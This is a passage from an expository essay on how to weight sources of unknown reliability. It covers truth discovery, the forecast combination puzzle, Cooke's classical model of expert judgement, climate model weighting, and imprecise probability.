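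The weights depend on the prior, and there is no fully satisfactory way to avoid choosing one. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that without a prior, no rule for using track records is best for every possible set of reliabilities. Putting each source's proportion of correct reports straight into the log-odds formula would give infinite weight to a source that was right three times out of three, and that source would overrule everyone else. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a different weight, the proportion of correct reports minus 1/2, which is always finite but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

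### Learning from agreement

Sometimes nobody ever finds out which of the earlier reports were right. We can still learn about the sources from how often they agree with each other. If two sources make independent mistakes and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If we double this and subtract 1, we get

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Consider again the sources that are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The expert agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and the others agree with each other on 52%. Doubling and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If we multiply the two numbers that involve the expert and divide by the third, everything about the other sources cancels:

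(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64.

The expert is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. If we can rule out 10%, we have identified the expert without checking any answers and can raise our accuracy on later questions from 79.2% to 90%.

This takes at least three sources, because two sources have only one rate of agreement, and we can't tell from it which source is better. It can also take many questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of each rate is about five percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between 58% and 52%.

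Computer scientists have developed many such methods, which they call truth discovery. Most start by giving every source the same weight, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015). The methods use these weights to estimate the true answers, then give more weight to the sources that agree with those estimates more often. They repeat the two steps until the results stop changing.

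*Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) illustrates such a procedure with five simulated voters and ten yes-or-no questions. The voters' probabilities of being right were 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92. The majority was right on only six questions. The fifth voter happened to be right on all ten, so this voter agreed with the majority on only six and at first looked like the second-worst in the group. After enough repetitions of its two steps, the procedure estimated this voter's reliability at 0.91 and the fourth voter's at 0.18. It counted the fourth voter's answers as evidence for the opposite answers, and the answers it produced were right on all ten questions.

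Baharad and colleagues also ran larger simulations, in which the voters' reliabilities could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Simple majority was right about 69% of the time, even with many voters. The procedure was right about 94% of the time when it had 100 questions to learn from.

### What learning from agreement requires

Learning from agreement depends on assumptions that can be hard to check. Most methods assume that a source has the same probability of being right on every question. If a website is good on politics and bad on medicine, we can learn little about its medical reports from its agreement with other sources on politics. Li and colleagues describe methods that estimate a separate reliability for each topic, but these need enough questions on every topic.

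If we replace every source's reliability p by 1 − p and reverse the correct answer to every question, all the reports are exactly as probable as before, so we also need a reason to prefer one explanation to its mirror image. The expert who might have been right 10% of the time was an example. Baharad and colleagues exclude the mirror image by assuming that a unanimous group is more likely to be right than wrong. In their simulations this assumption was often only just true, and most of the procedure's failures came from choosing the mirror image and getting every answer wrong.

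Starting from equal weights can also cause errors, because the first estimates then follow the majority. Li and colleagues mention a task in which 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of 18 systems. In such cases, they recommend starting from better information, such as a few checked answers or one trusted source.

The most important assumption is that the sources make their mistakes independently. Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, show what happens if they don't. They judge each source by its average squared distance from the others. For numerical reports, the expected value of this distance is

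f + μ − 2b × b̄,

where f is the source's expected squared error, μ is the average of these errors over all the sources, b is how far the source's reports are too high on average, and b̄ is the average of b over all the sources. If b̄ is zero, the distance increases with f, so the worst sources are furthest from the others.

Now suppose that almost all of a group of thermometers read 10 degrees too high and one is accurate. For a faulty thermometer, f, μ and b × b̄ are all about 100, so the distance is about 100 + 100 − 200 = 0. For the accurate one, f and b are both 0, so the distance is about 100 and it looks like the worst thermometer. Without assumptions about shared errors, Meir and colleagues can guarantee a larger expected distance for a source than for a better-than-average one only if the first source's error is more than nine times the average.

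Copying is an extreme kind of shared error. Suppose that one of the sources that are right 60% of the time starts copying the other. They now agree on every question, and each still agrees with the expert on 58%. The formula that identified the expert gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/1 = 0.0256,

so the expert now seems to be right only 58% of the time. The same calculation for either of the other two gives 0.16 × 1/0.16 = 1, so they seem to be infallible. Someone who relies on these estimates will ignore the expert and be right only 60% of the time, which is worse than following a random source. Asking more questions makes the estimates more precise, but no more accurate.

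Li and colleagues describe methods that detect copying from shared mistakes. Sources that make many of the same mistakes are probably not independent, whereas two good sources will often arrive at the same correct answer independently. Shared mistakes don't reveal a source that copies from a very good one, because the two have few mistakes in common. Using them also requires some idea of which answers are mistakes, so the methods estimate the copying and the truth together. Outside evidence can help, such as records of which Twitter users follow each other and repeat each other's posts.

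### Testing rankings for consistency

Liberatore (2016), in *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment*, examines how much can be achieved with a test that requires neither a track record nor a long list of questions. In this test, one assumes a ranking of the sources and compares the merged result with their reports. The simplest ranking only divides the sources into reliable and unreliable. A division passes if the merged result contradicts every source assumed to be unreliable and none of the others.

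If every source supplies only one report, the test doesn't narrow anything down, because we have nothing else from a source to compare its report with. Liberatore proved that the divisions that pass in this case correspond exactly to the maximal consistent subsets of the reports, which we could have found without assuming anything about reliability.

The test is more useful when sources make several statements. Of the eight ways to divide the mayor's three experts into reliable and unreliable ones, six fail, including the one that Liberatore has the mayor choose by tossing coins. One of the two that pass trusts only Akai and Connors, and the other trusts only Bialetti. In general, the strictest version of the test selects the divisions that trust as many complete sources as possible without contradiction.

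Both remaining divisions imply that the mass of earth is small, but they disagree about the subsoil. The mayor therefore reaches the same conclusions as when he considered all possible weights. As with merging under all weights, the result of the test doesn't depend on how many sources support a report, so copying can't mislead him. But the same two divisions would remain even if a hundred independent experts had examined the hillside and agreed with Bialetti, which would give the mayor a very good reason not to build the wall.

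## How equal weights perform in forecasting, expert judgement and climate models

Unlike the mayor, economists who combine forecasts of growth or inflation usually have a record of how accurate each source has been. In 1969, Bates and Granger showed how to calculate the best weights from the sizes of the forecasters' errors and the correlations between those errors. But when economists estimate these weights from past data, the combined forecast is often less accurate than a simple average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

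### The cost of estimating weights

Suppose that two forecasts of the same quantity are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are uncorrelated. The errors have a variance of 1 for the first forecast and 1.5 for the second. If the first forecast has a weight of w and the second has 1 − w, the error of the combined forecast has a variance of

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.5.

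The best value of w is 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Ignoring a 50% difference between the two error variances therefore raises the combined variance by only about 4%.

In practice, nobody knows the best weight, so forecasters have to estimate it from past errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, calculate what this costs. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the variance rises by

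(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts).

The difference between the two forecasts has a variance of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the results are these:

| Standard error of the estimated weight | Variance with the estimated weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 0.05 | 0.606 | 0.625 |
| 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.15 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
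| 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.625 |

The estimated weight does worse than equal weights if its standard error is above 0.1, which is the distance between 1/2 and the best weight. For any two unbiased forecasts, the threshold equals this distance. If the second forecast had an error variance of 4, the best weight on the first would be 0.8, and an estimated weight would do better than equal weights if its standard error was below 0.3.

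Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give a formula that can be used to work out how long a record regression needs to estimate weights. For two forecasts, estimating the weights adds about 1/T of the variance of the best combination, where T is the number of past forecasts. In the example this is 0.6/T, which is less than 0.025 only if T is above 24, or more than six years of quarterly forecasts. If an unpredictable shock with a variance of 1 also affects both forecasts equally, the added variance is 1.6/T and the record must be longer than 16 years. These figures are the best case for regression, because the formula assumes that the forecasters' relative accuracy never changes.

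Claeskens and colleagues also point out that people usually estimate the weights from the same data used to make the forecasts, so the weights and the forecasts are not independent. The combined forecast can then be biased even if none of the original forecasts is, and it may be worse than some of them.

Correlated errors make the best weights harder to estimate, because a small mistake about the correlation can change the weights a lot. If the errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the best weights would be about 1.35 for the first forecast and −0.35 for the second. If the correlation were 0.85, they would be about 1.10 and −0.10. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports a common recommendation to ignore these correlations and base the weights only on the size of each forecaster's errors.

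### Evidence from economic and epidemic forecasts

Stock and Watson's 2004 study compared ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best schemes often adapted the weights to past data little or not at all. Smith and Wallis ran simulations and reanalysed an earlier study by Stock and Watson. They attributed the success of simple averages to errors in estimating the weights, and concluded that the simple average's advantage in that study had "no practical significance".

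The puzzle is therefore milder than its name suggests, since estimated weights can fail to improve on equal ones without being much worse. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that such comparisons are hard to interpret because, when two combinations use the same forecasting models, variability in the models can easily obscure even large differences due to the weights.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little gain, so Elliott and Liao examined how large the gains can be. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly forecasts of the American economy since 1968. From its forecasts of real GDP up to 2019, they formed every group of three forecasters who had all made predictions in more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. When they tested the estimated weights on data not used to estimate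 them, the simple average was more accurate in about half of the groups.

The forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair's errors were positively correlated. Elliott and Liao show that the gains from unequal weights are often small under these conditions. With three equally accurate forecasters and no negative correlations or weights, the gain is largest when two have uncorrelated errors and the third's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. If each forecaster's error variance is 1, excluding unpredictable variation, averaging all three forecasts gives an error variance of 5/9, or about 0.56. Leaving out the third forecaster and weighting the other two equally gives the lowest possible variance, 0.50.

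Changes in the economy may also cause the puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that sudden changes in the process that generates the data can make estimated weights unstable. For example, a forecaster who did well when inflation was low may do badly when it rises. A longer record would reduce the random error in the weights, but much of that record could be out of date.

Missing forecasts also make records less useful. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies inflation surveys in which no forecaster took part in every quarter. It uses the simple average of the available forecasts as its main benchmark because that average is hard to beat in practice.

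*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared equal weights with weights based on past performance, using predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. The two did about equally well on cases. On deaths, performance weights improved the combined forecast from computer models but worsened the one from human forecasters. When the researchers filled in missing forecasts in a different way, performance weights helped the humans and hurt the models. Because the result depends so much on how missing forecasts are handled, it is weak evidence for either kind of weight.

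Some recent work tries to improve on the simple average without estimating many weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adjusting the combined forecast based on its past errors. For example, if the average has recently been too low, a forecaster can raise the next one. Correcting only the average requires fewer estimates than correcting each forecast separately.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains a neural network to estimate the best weights and forecasts directly. The training data are artificial series, each a mixture of two standard forecasting models, so the right weight is always known. The paper presents this as a resolution of the puzzle. But in the artificial series the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it differs from 1/2 by 0.25 on average. There is less to gain from a good estimate among professional forecasters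 who are nearly equally accurate.

### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

Engineers and scientists often need expert judgement when they have too little data for ordinary forecasting, for example when studying a volcano or a melting ice sheet. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the correct answers or will learn them later, but the experts do not know them when they reply.

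Experts usually give three numbers for each question. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If an expert's probabilities are right, about one true value in twenty should fall in each outer range.

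The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the results fit these probabilities. It is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would get results at least this far from the expected ones. Here are the scores for two invented experts who answer 20 questions:

| | Lowest range | Second range | Third range | Highest range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
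| Expected number of true values | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Both are overconfident, since too many true values fall in the outer ranges, but only A's results could easily be due to chance.

An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so a second score measures how informative the answers are. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold get no weight, and the analyst chooses the threshold that gives the combined distribution the best score. If A and B were equally informative and both passed the threshold, A would have about a hundred times B's weight.

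These weights are much more unequal than any in the two-forecast example. If they reflected only luck on a few test questions, they would be much worse than equal weights.

### Testing the classical model on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but the scores were calculated on the same questions that had determined the weights.

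A fairer test would score the weights on the questions the studies were meant to answer, but those answers seldom become known. Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

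The advantage of performance weights over equal weights varied a lot. The combined score with performance weights was about seven times as high in one study but less than half as high in another. Performance weights did best when the best expert in the group had good statistical accuracy.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their statistical accuracy was lower on average, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but they did better overall because their distributions were much more informative. In the earlier 33 studies, these distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weights when at least half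 of the questions were available for setting the weights.

A perfectly accurate expert would score 0.5 on average, so neither 0.43 nor 0.54 is alarming. Doubling the informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% range, which could be very useful to someone designing a flood barrier. But the comparison relies on the same product of two scores that the method uses to weight the experts. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

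Cooke and colleagues also tested how well the experts could estimate single values. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

Across all the studies, averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 65% larger than performance weighting did, and 46% larger than combining whole distributions with equal weights did. Equal weighting of whole distributions therefore gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting, so most of the improvement came from asking experts about their uncertainty. These comparisons used the same questions that set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that in tests on new questions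 from older studies, the performance-weighted estimate was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one 74% of the time.

### Disputes about the classical model

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the advantage of performance weights would carry over to new questions, and whether the method gives experts a reason to state their beliefs honestly. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the others and scored the combined distribution on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same technique and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies, but not in a set of 40.

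Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised. His objection to the technique is that removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who answered it badly. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and that we weight them by how probable each made the results. After five heads and five tails, they have equal weights, and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If we remove one of the tails, the first expert has four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of heads is

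4/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The missing tail therefore gets a probability of only 0.32, while equal weights would give it 0.50. This shows that the technique can be biased against performance weights, and that a single result can greatly change weights based on a short record. Removing larger sets of questions, as Colson and Cooke did, makes the weights depend on even fewer answers.

The differences in accuracy between experts are very unlikely to be due to luck alone. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly exchanging answers among the members of each group, a thousand times for each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the scrambled groups, whereas luck alone would produce this result in only two or three.

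Cooke and colleagues infer from this that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights, but that doesn't follow. The two forecasts with error variances of 1 and 1.5 also differ in accuracy, but equal weights are still better than an estimated weight with a standard error of 0.15. Which weights are better depends on how large the differences in accuracy are compared with the error in estimating them, so the tests on new questions are more relevant evidence.

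The statistical accuracy score assumes that the test questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If an unexpected recession affects all the regions, a good expert can miss every question. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that a test meant to reject 5% of experts with correct probabilities could reject up to 68% of them when the questions were related.

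In three social science studies, each with 18 to 21 related questions, Calleo estimated that the questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, assuming that the questions in each were equivalent to between half and four-fifths as many independent ones. Depending on the assumption, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. The weights are therefore less certain than they appear, although a correction of this size would change them little in most studies.

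Performance weights have the strongest support where experts differ widely and there are good test questions. Colson and Cooke mention the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. It selected a small group of "superforecasters" based on their results, in effect giving no weight to 98% of its participants. Selecting this strictly requires many participants and many questions with known answers.

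### From model democracy to assessed warming

Climate scientists face a different problem, because nobody can check a model's projection for 2100 today. Many research groups have their own models, which they run under the same scenarios. Scientists long tended to average the results and count each model once, a practice known as "one model, one vote" or "model democracy". The climate scientist Reto Knutti questioned it in 2010 in an article called *The end of model democracy?*

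The problem became harder to ignore with CMIP6, the generation of models used for the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The climate researcher Zeke Hausfather explains in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* that about 20% of these models project 5°C or more of warming when atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C. If eight of ten models gave 3°C and the other two gave 5.5°C, the simple average would be 3.5°C.

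The IPCC therefore stopped treating the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) explains that the IPCC judged them against evidence from past climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of physical processes. It then published "assessed" warming estimates that combine the projections with this evidence. The simple average of all the models can be up to 0.7°C warmer in 2100 than the IPCC's estimate, according to the news story *Use of ‘too hot’ climate models exaggerates impacts of global warming* (2022).

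But the assessed estimates do not cover everything researchers need. Someone studying regional floods needs daily rainfall, which has to come from individual models. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, Hausfather and his co-authors explain that the IPCC's approach left such researchers with a problem. Many went on using simple averages. Climate Foresight describes a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after about 5°C of warming by 2100 and 18°C by 2300, an outcome considered extremely unlikely.

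Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. Among other things, they suggested using only models whose warming is within the range the IPCC considers likely. They also suggested reporting what would happen at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. A hot model can then still be useful for studying a world 2°C warmer, even if it reaches that temperature too early.

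Both methods avoid calculating a precise weight for every model. Screening gives some models a weight of zero and the rest equal weights, much like Elliott and Liao's advice to drop some forecasters and average the rest. But screening doesn't protect against mistakes about which models to drop. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied to Hausfather and colleagues that assessments of climate impacts should not discount hot models. Such models are worth keeping for studying worst cases, since even unlikely warming matters if the damage would be very great, but that doesn't mean they should count equally in a best estimate.

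Equal weights do worse here than in economic forecasting partly because the hot models err in a known direction. The earlier calculation assumed unbiased forecasts. If the second forecast were too high by 1 on average, the equally weighted average would be too high by 0.5, and its mean squared error would rise from 0.625 to 0.625 + 0.5² = 0.875. Averaging more models with the same bias would not remove that bias.

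### One reliability for every claim

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a related assumption, that all claims are equally reliable, on the memory of an AI agent, which has to decide what to believe when claims conflict about something such as where a person works. In artificial sequences of claims, a Bayesian memory that gave every claim the same reliability scored 67.1 out of 100 for identifying the current truth, compared with 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. When Singh supplied the true reliability of each claim in sequences where it varied, the Bayesian memory scored 100 and keeping the latest claim scored 74.3. In a separate test with 60 written scenarios, a language model estimated reliability from the wording, so that "I think" counted for less than "confirmed". In the four realistic kinds of scenario, where wording was a good guide to the truth,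 the Bayesian memory scored 100 on average, compared with 67 for keeping the latest claim. In a fifth kind, where the false claims were the confident ones, the Bayesian memory scored 0 and keeping the latest claim scored 42.

### Protection against estimation error

The success of simple averages does not necessarily support the principle of indifference, because the reasons for using equal weights are different. Economists often have a reason to trust one forecaster more than another, because one has a better record. They may still use equal weights because the record is too short to show how much better that forecaster is, and a wrong estimate can cause larger errors than ignoring the difference.

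This reason becomes weaker as the record grows or the differences between the sources become clearer. It also doesn't always favour exactly equal weights. Suppose again that the best weight is 0.6 and that its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The estimated weight and equal weights both give a variance of 0.625, but a weight halfway between 1/2 and the estimate gives 0.6125. How far it is best to move from 1/2 towards the estimate depends on how much the sources are likely to differ.

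The mayor had no records from which to estimate weights, so he had no estimation error to avoid. He could not use the economists' defence of equal weights because he had no reason to believe that the best weights for his three experts were close to equal.

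## Indifference when probabilities are deeply uncertain

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they don't. The mayor faced uncertainty because he couldn't tell from what he knew how likely each expert was to be right, yet he had to act before the landslide. Uncertainty is deep when the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities, or even the list of possibilities.

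The principle of indifference turns uncertainty into risk by giving every possibility the same probability. But many people don't choose as if they had assigned equal probabilities, and some decision rules don't require them to.

### Ellsberg's bets

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of these bets pays 1 if it wins:

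| Bet | Winning colours | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. If they were maximising their expected winnings, the first preference would mean they think red is more likely than blue. The second would mean they think blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that blue is more likely than red. Someone who follows the principle of indifference gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and has no preference in either choice.

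One explanation is that people dislike betting on unknown probabilities. Another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people suspect a trick. Someone who offers you a bet may know more than you do, so it makes sense to avoid bets whose odds that person could have manipulated. Some experiments suggest that these preferences are less common than researchers once thought.

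If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on blue or yellow, your chance of winning is half the proportion of blue marbles plus half the proportion of yellow ones, which is 1/3 whatever the mixture. This is the same chance as betting on red, and you don't have to believe that the urn contains as many blue marbles as yellow ones.

### The picnic and the museum

Laplace's rule for decisions is to treat all possible states of the world as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average value. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, and a museum is worth 4 either way. The picnic has an average value of 5, so someone following the rule would choose it.

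Now suppose that we list three states, a dry day, a wet morning and a wet afternoon, and that rain at either time ruins the picnic. The average value of the picnic falls to 10/3, or about 3.33, and the rule selects the museum, although we have learned nothing about the weather. This is the partition problem from the cube factory, and here it changes a decision.

In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor proposed a condition that excludes such reversals. If each option has the same outcome in one state as in another, listing the two states separately should not change the choice. Laplace's rule violates this condition, but maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, satisfies it. The worst outcome is 0 for the picnic and 4 for the museum, however many kinds of rain we list.

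But maximin's recommendation can change because of a benefit that doesn't depend on your choice. Suppose that a relative promises you a gift worth 5 if it rains, wherever you are. The picnic is now worth 10 if it's dry and 5 if it rains, and the museum 4 and 9, so maximin now recommends the picnic instead of the museum. Under Laplace's rule, the gift raises both averages by 2.5 and doesn't affect the decision. Milnor proved that no rule can pass both tests and also meet a few other modest conditions, such as treating the states symmetrically.

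Maximin also depends only on each option's worst case. Following it, we would choose the museum over a picnic worth 3.9 in the rain and 1,000 in the sun. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule, called maxmin expected utility. We start with a set of probabilities instead of one, calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the set, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

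If we think the probability of a dry day is between 0.3 and 0.7, the picnic's lowest expected value is 3, so we choose the museum. If we can narrow the range to 0.45–0.7, the lowest expected value is 4.5, so we choose the picnic. Dividing the rain into mornings and afternoons changes neither choice, as long as we keep the same range for dry days. The rule also fits Ellsberg's choices, because the lowest chance of winning is higher for bet I (1/3) than for bet II (0), and higher for bet IV (2/3) than for bet III (1/3).

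The rule is the same as maximising expected value when the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains all of them. Between these extremes, the rule's recommendation depends on where we set the limits, as it did when we limited the weights of sources.

### The case for sets of probabilities

A set of probabilities can represent beliefs as well as guide decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that, on some evidence, settling on a number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". On this view, someone who knows nothing about a coin shouldn't give heads a probability of 1/2, or any other single number. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 represents their belief. The philosopher James Joyce compared the set to a committee in which each member has a definite opinion. The committee as a whole believes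 only what all its members agree on.

Joyce defended imprecise probability in a 2010 article and thought it could represent how much evidence a person has. The untested coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1, while a coin known to be fair gets only 1/2. These ranges distinguish the two coins even for someone who will bet only once, which a single probability couldn't do for Popper's penny.

Sets of probabilities can also represent the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. Suppose you have no preference between a gift of 4 and a bet that pays 10 if an untested coin lands heads. If you are indifferent, you should take the gift once it rises to 4.01. If you are undecided, the extra 0.01 probably won't settle the choice, because you still don't know how to compare the two. In the same way, not knowing how reliable two sources are differs from judging them equally reliable.

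Averaging experts' probabilities with equal weights, the simplest way to combine them, can also lose a judgment that the experts share. Suppose two experts agree that events X and Y are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The averages for X and for Y are both 1/2, so independence would require a probability of 1/4 for both happening. But the experts' own probabilities for both happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, or about 0.28. Under the averaged probabilities, X and Y are therefore dependent, although both experts consider them independent. Keeping both opinions in a set preserves this agreement.

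This argument is weaker than it looks when the aim is to find the truth. If you think either expert may be right, seeing X happen is a reason to trust the one who thought X likely, which makes Y more likely too. The averaged opinion raises the probability of Y from 1/2 to 5/9 when X happens, which is what you should conclude if you gave each expert an even chance of being right. But if the aim is to report what the experts believe, the average misrepresents them.

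The width of the range is also difficult to use as a measure of ignorance. If one witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says that it favours tails, you have more evidence than someone who has heard nothing, but your range may still be wide because the evidence conflicts.

### Dilation, inertia and indecision

Roger White raised an objection to imprecise probability in 2010. Suppose a friend knows whether a statement X is true and you have no idea. She writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. She has painted over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. She tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up.

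Before you saw the result, your probability for heads was 1/2. Now you know that the coin landed heads exactly if X is true, so your probability for heads is the same as your probability for X, which is the whole range from 0 to 1. This is dilation, as with Ann and Ben's opinions about the coin and the rain. Seeing "not X" would have had the same effect. White finds it absurd to hold a definite opinion about a fair coin while knowing that you will lose it when you see the result.

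Defenders of imprecise probability reply that the two results leave you in different states. If "X" faces up, you conclude that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. If "not X" faces up, you conclude that it landed heads if and only if X is false. The range of probabilities for heads is the same in both cases, but the sets of probability functions that produce it differ, and each member of the committee has reasoned correctly. This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a practical problem. Someone who uses maxmin expected utility would value a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.5 before seeing the coin and at 0 afterwards, so they may prefer not to look. A person who gives X a probability of 1/2 by the principle of indifference avoids this problem, because they still give heads a probability of 1/2 after looking.

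A second difficulty is that someone who starts with every possible probability may be unable to learn. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and that your set contains every probability that the coin favours heads. Five heads in a row are 9⁵ = 59,049 times as likely if it favours heads as if it favours tails. But a starting probability of 1 in 59,050 rises only to 1/2, and lower starting probabilities stay below 1/2. After updating, the set still covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

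Some member of the committee can always remain unconvinced, like the single dissenter in merging under all weights. The remedy is similar, and involves excluding extreme starting probabilities. If the committee begins with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, all its members are more than 99.9% confident after five heads. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), Rinard uses such failures of learning to argue against representing ignorance by the full range of probabilities.

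In her next article, *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2014) considers whether a narrower range could solve the partition problem. Joyce and Brian Weatherson had suggested that someone who knows nothing about the cubes from the factory should give the same range of probabilities to every possibility, whether they divide the cubes by length or by area. Rinard proves that this is impossible unless the range includes 0 or 1.

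In her version, the sides are at most 2 feet long, and we can divide the lengths into two equal ranges or the areas into four. Suppose the committee's probabilities for each of these six ranges cover every value from 0.1 to 0.9. Some committee member then gives the smallest areas a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the other three area ranges together, but each of those must have at least 0.1. The same problem arises for any narrower interval of probabilities. The interval must be symmetric around 1/2, because whenever one length range has a probability of d, the other has 1 − d. So if the highest probability is d, the lowest is 1 − d, and a member who gives the smallest areas d has only 1 − d left for the other three area ranges, each of which must have at least that much.

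The full range from 0 to 1 avoids the contradiction but can make learning impossible. Rinard argues that cases like the cube factory are as hard for sets of probabilities as for single probabilities. She concludes that these cases give us no reason to prefer sets, not that we should reject them.

The third difficulty is making decisions. Elga imagines that someone offers you two bets on an untested coin, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. For someone whose set contains every probability of heads, each bet's expected value ranges from −10 to 15. Refusing both therefore seems permissible, even though accepting both guarantees a profit of 5.

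Elga claimed that no reasonable rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Critics then described a rule that does, which he acknowledged in an erratum. Bradley and Steele object that this rule gives strange results elsewhere, and think that refusing both bets can be legitimate. A person who gives heads a probability of 1/2 values each bet at 2.5 and accepts both, without needing a special rule.

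### Simple and complex cluelessness

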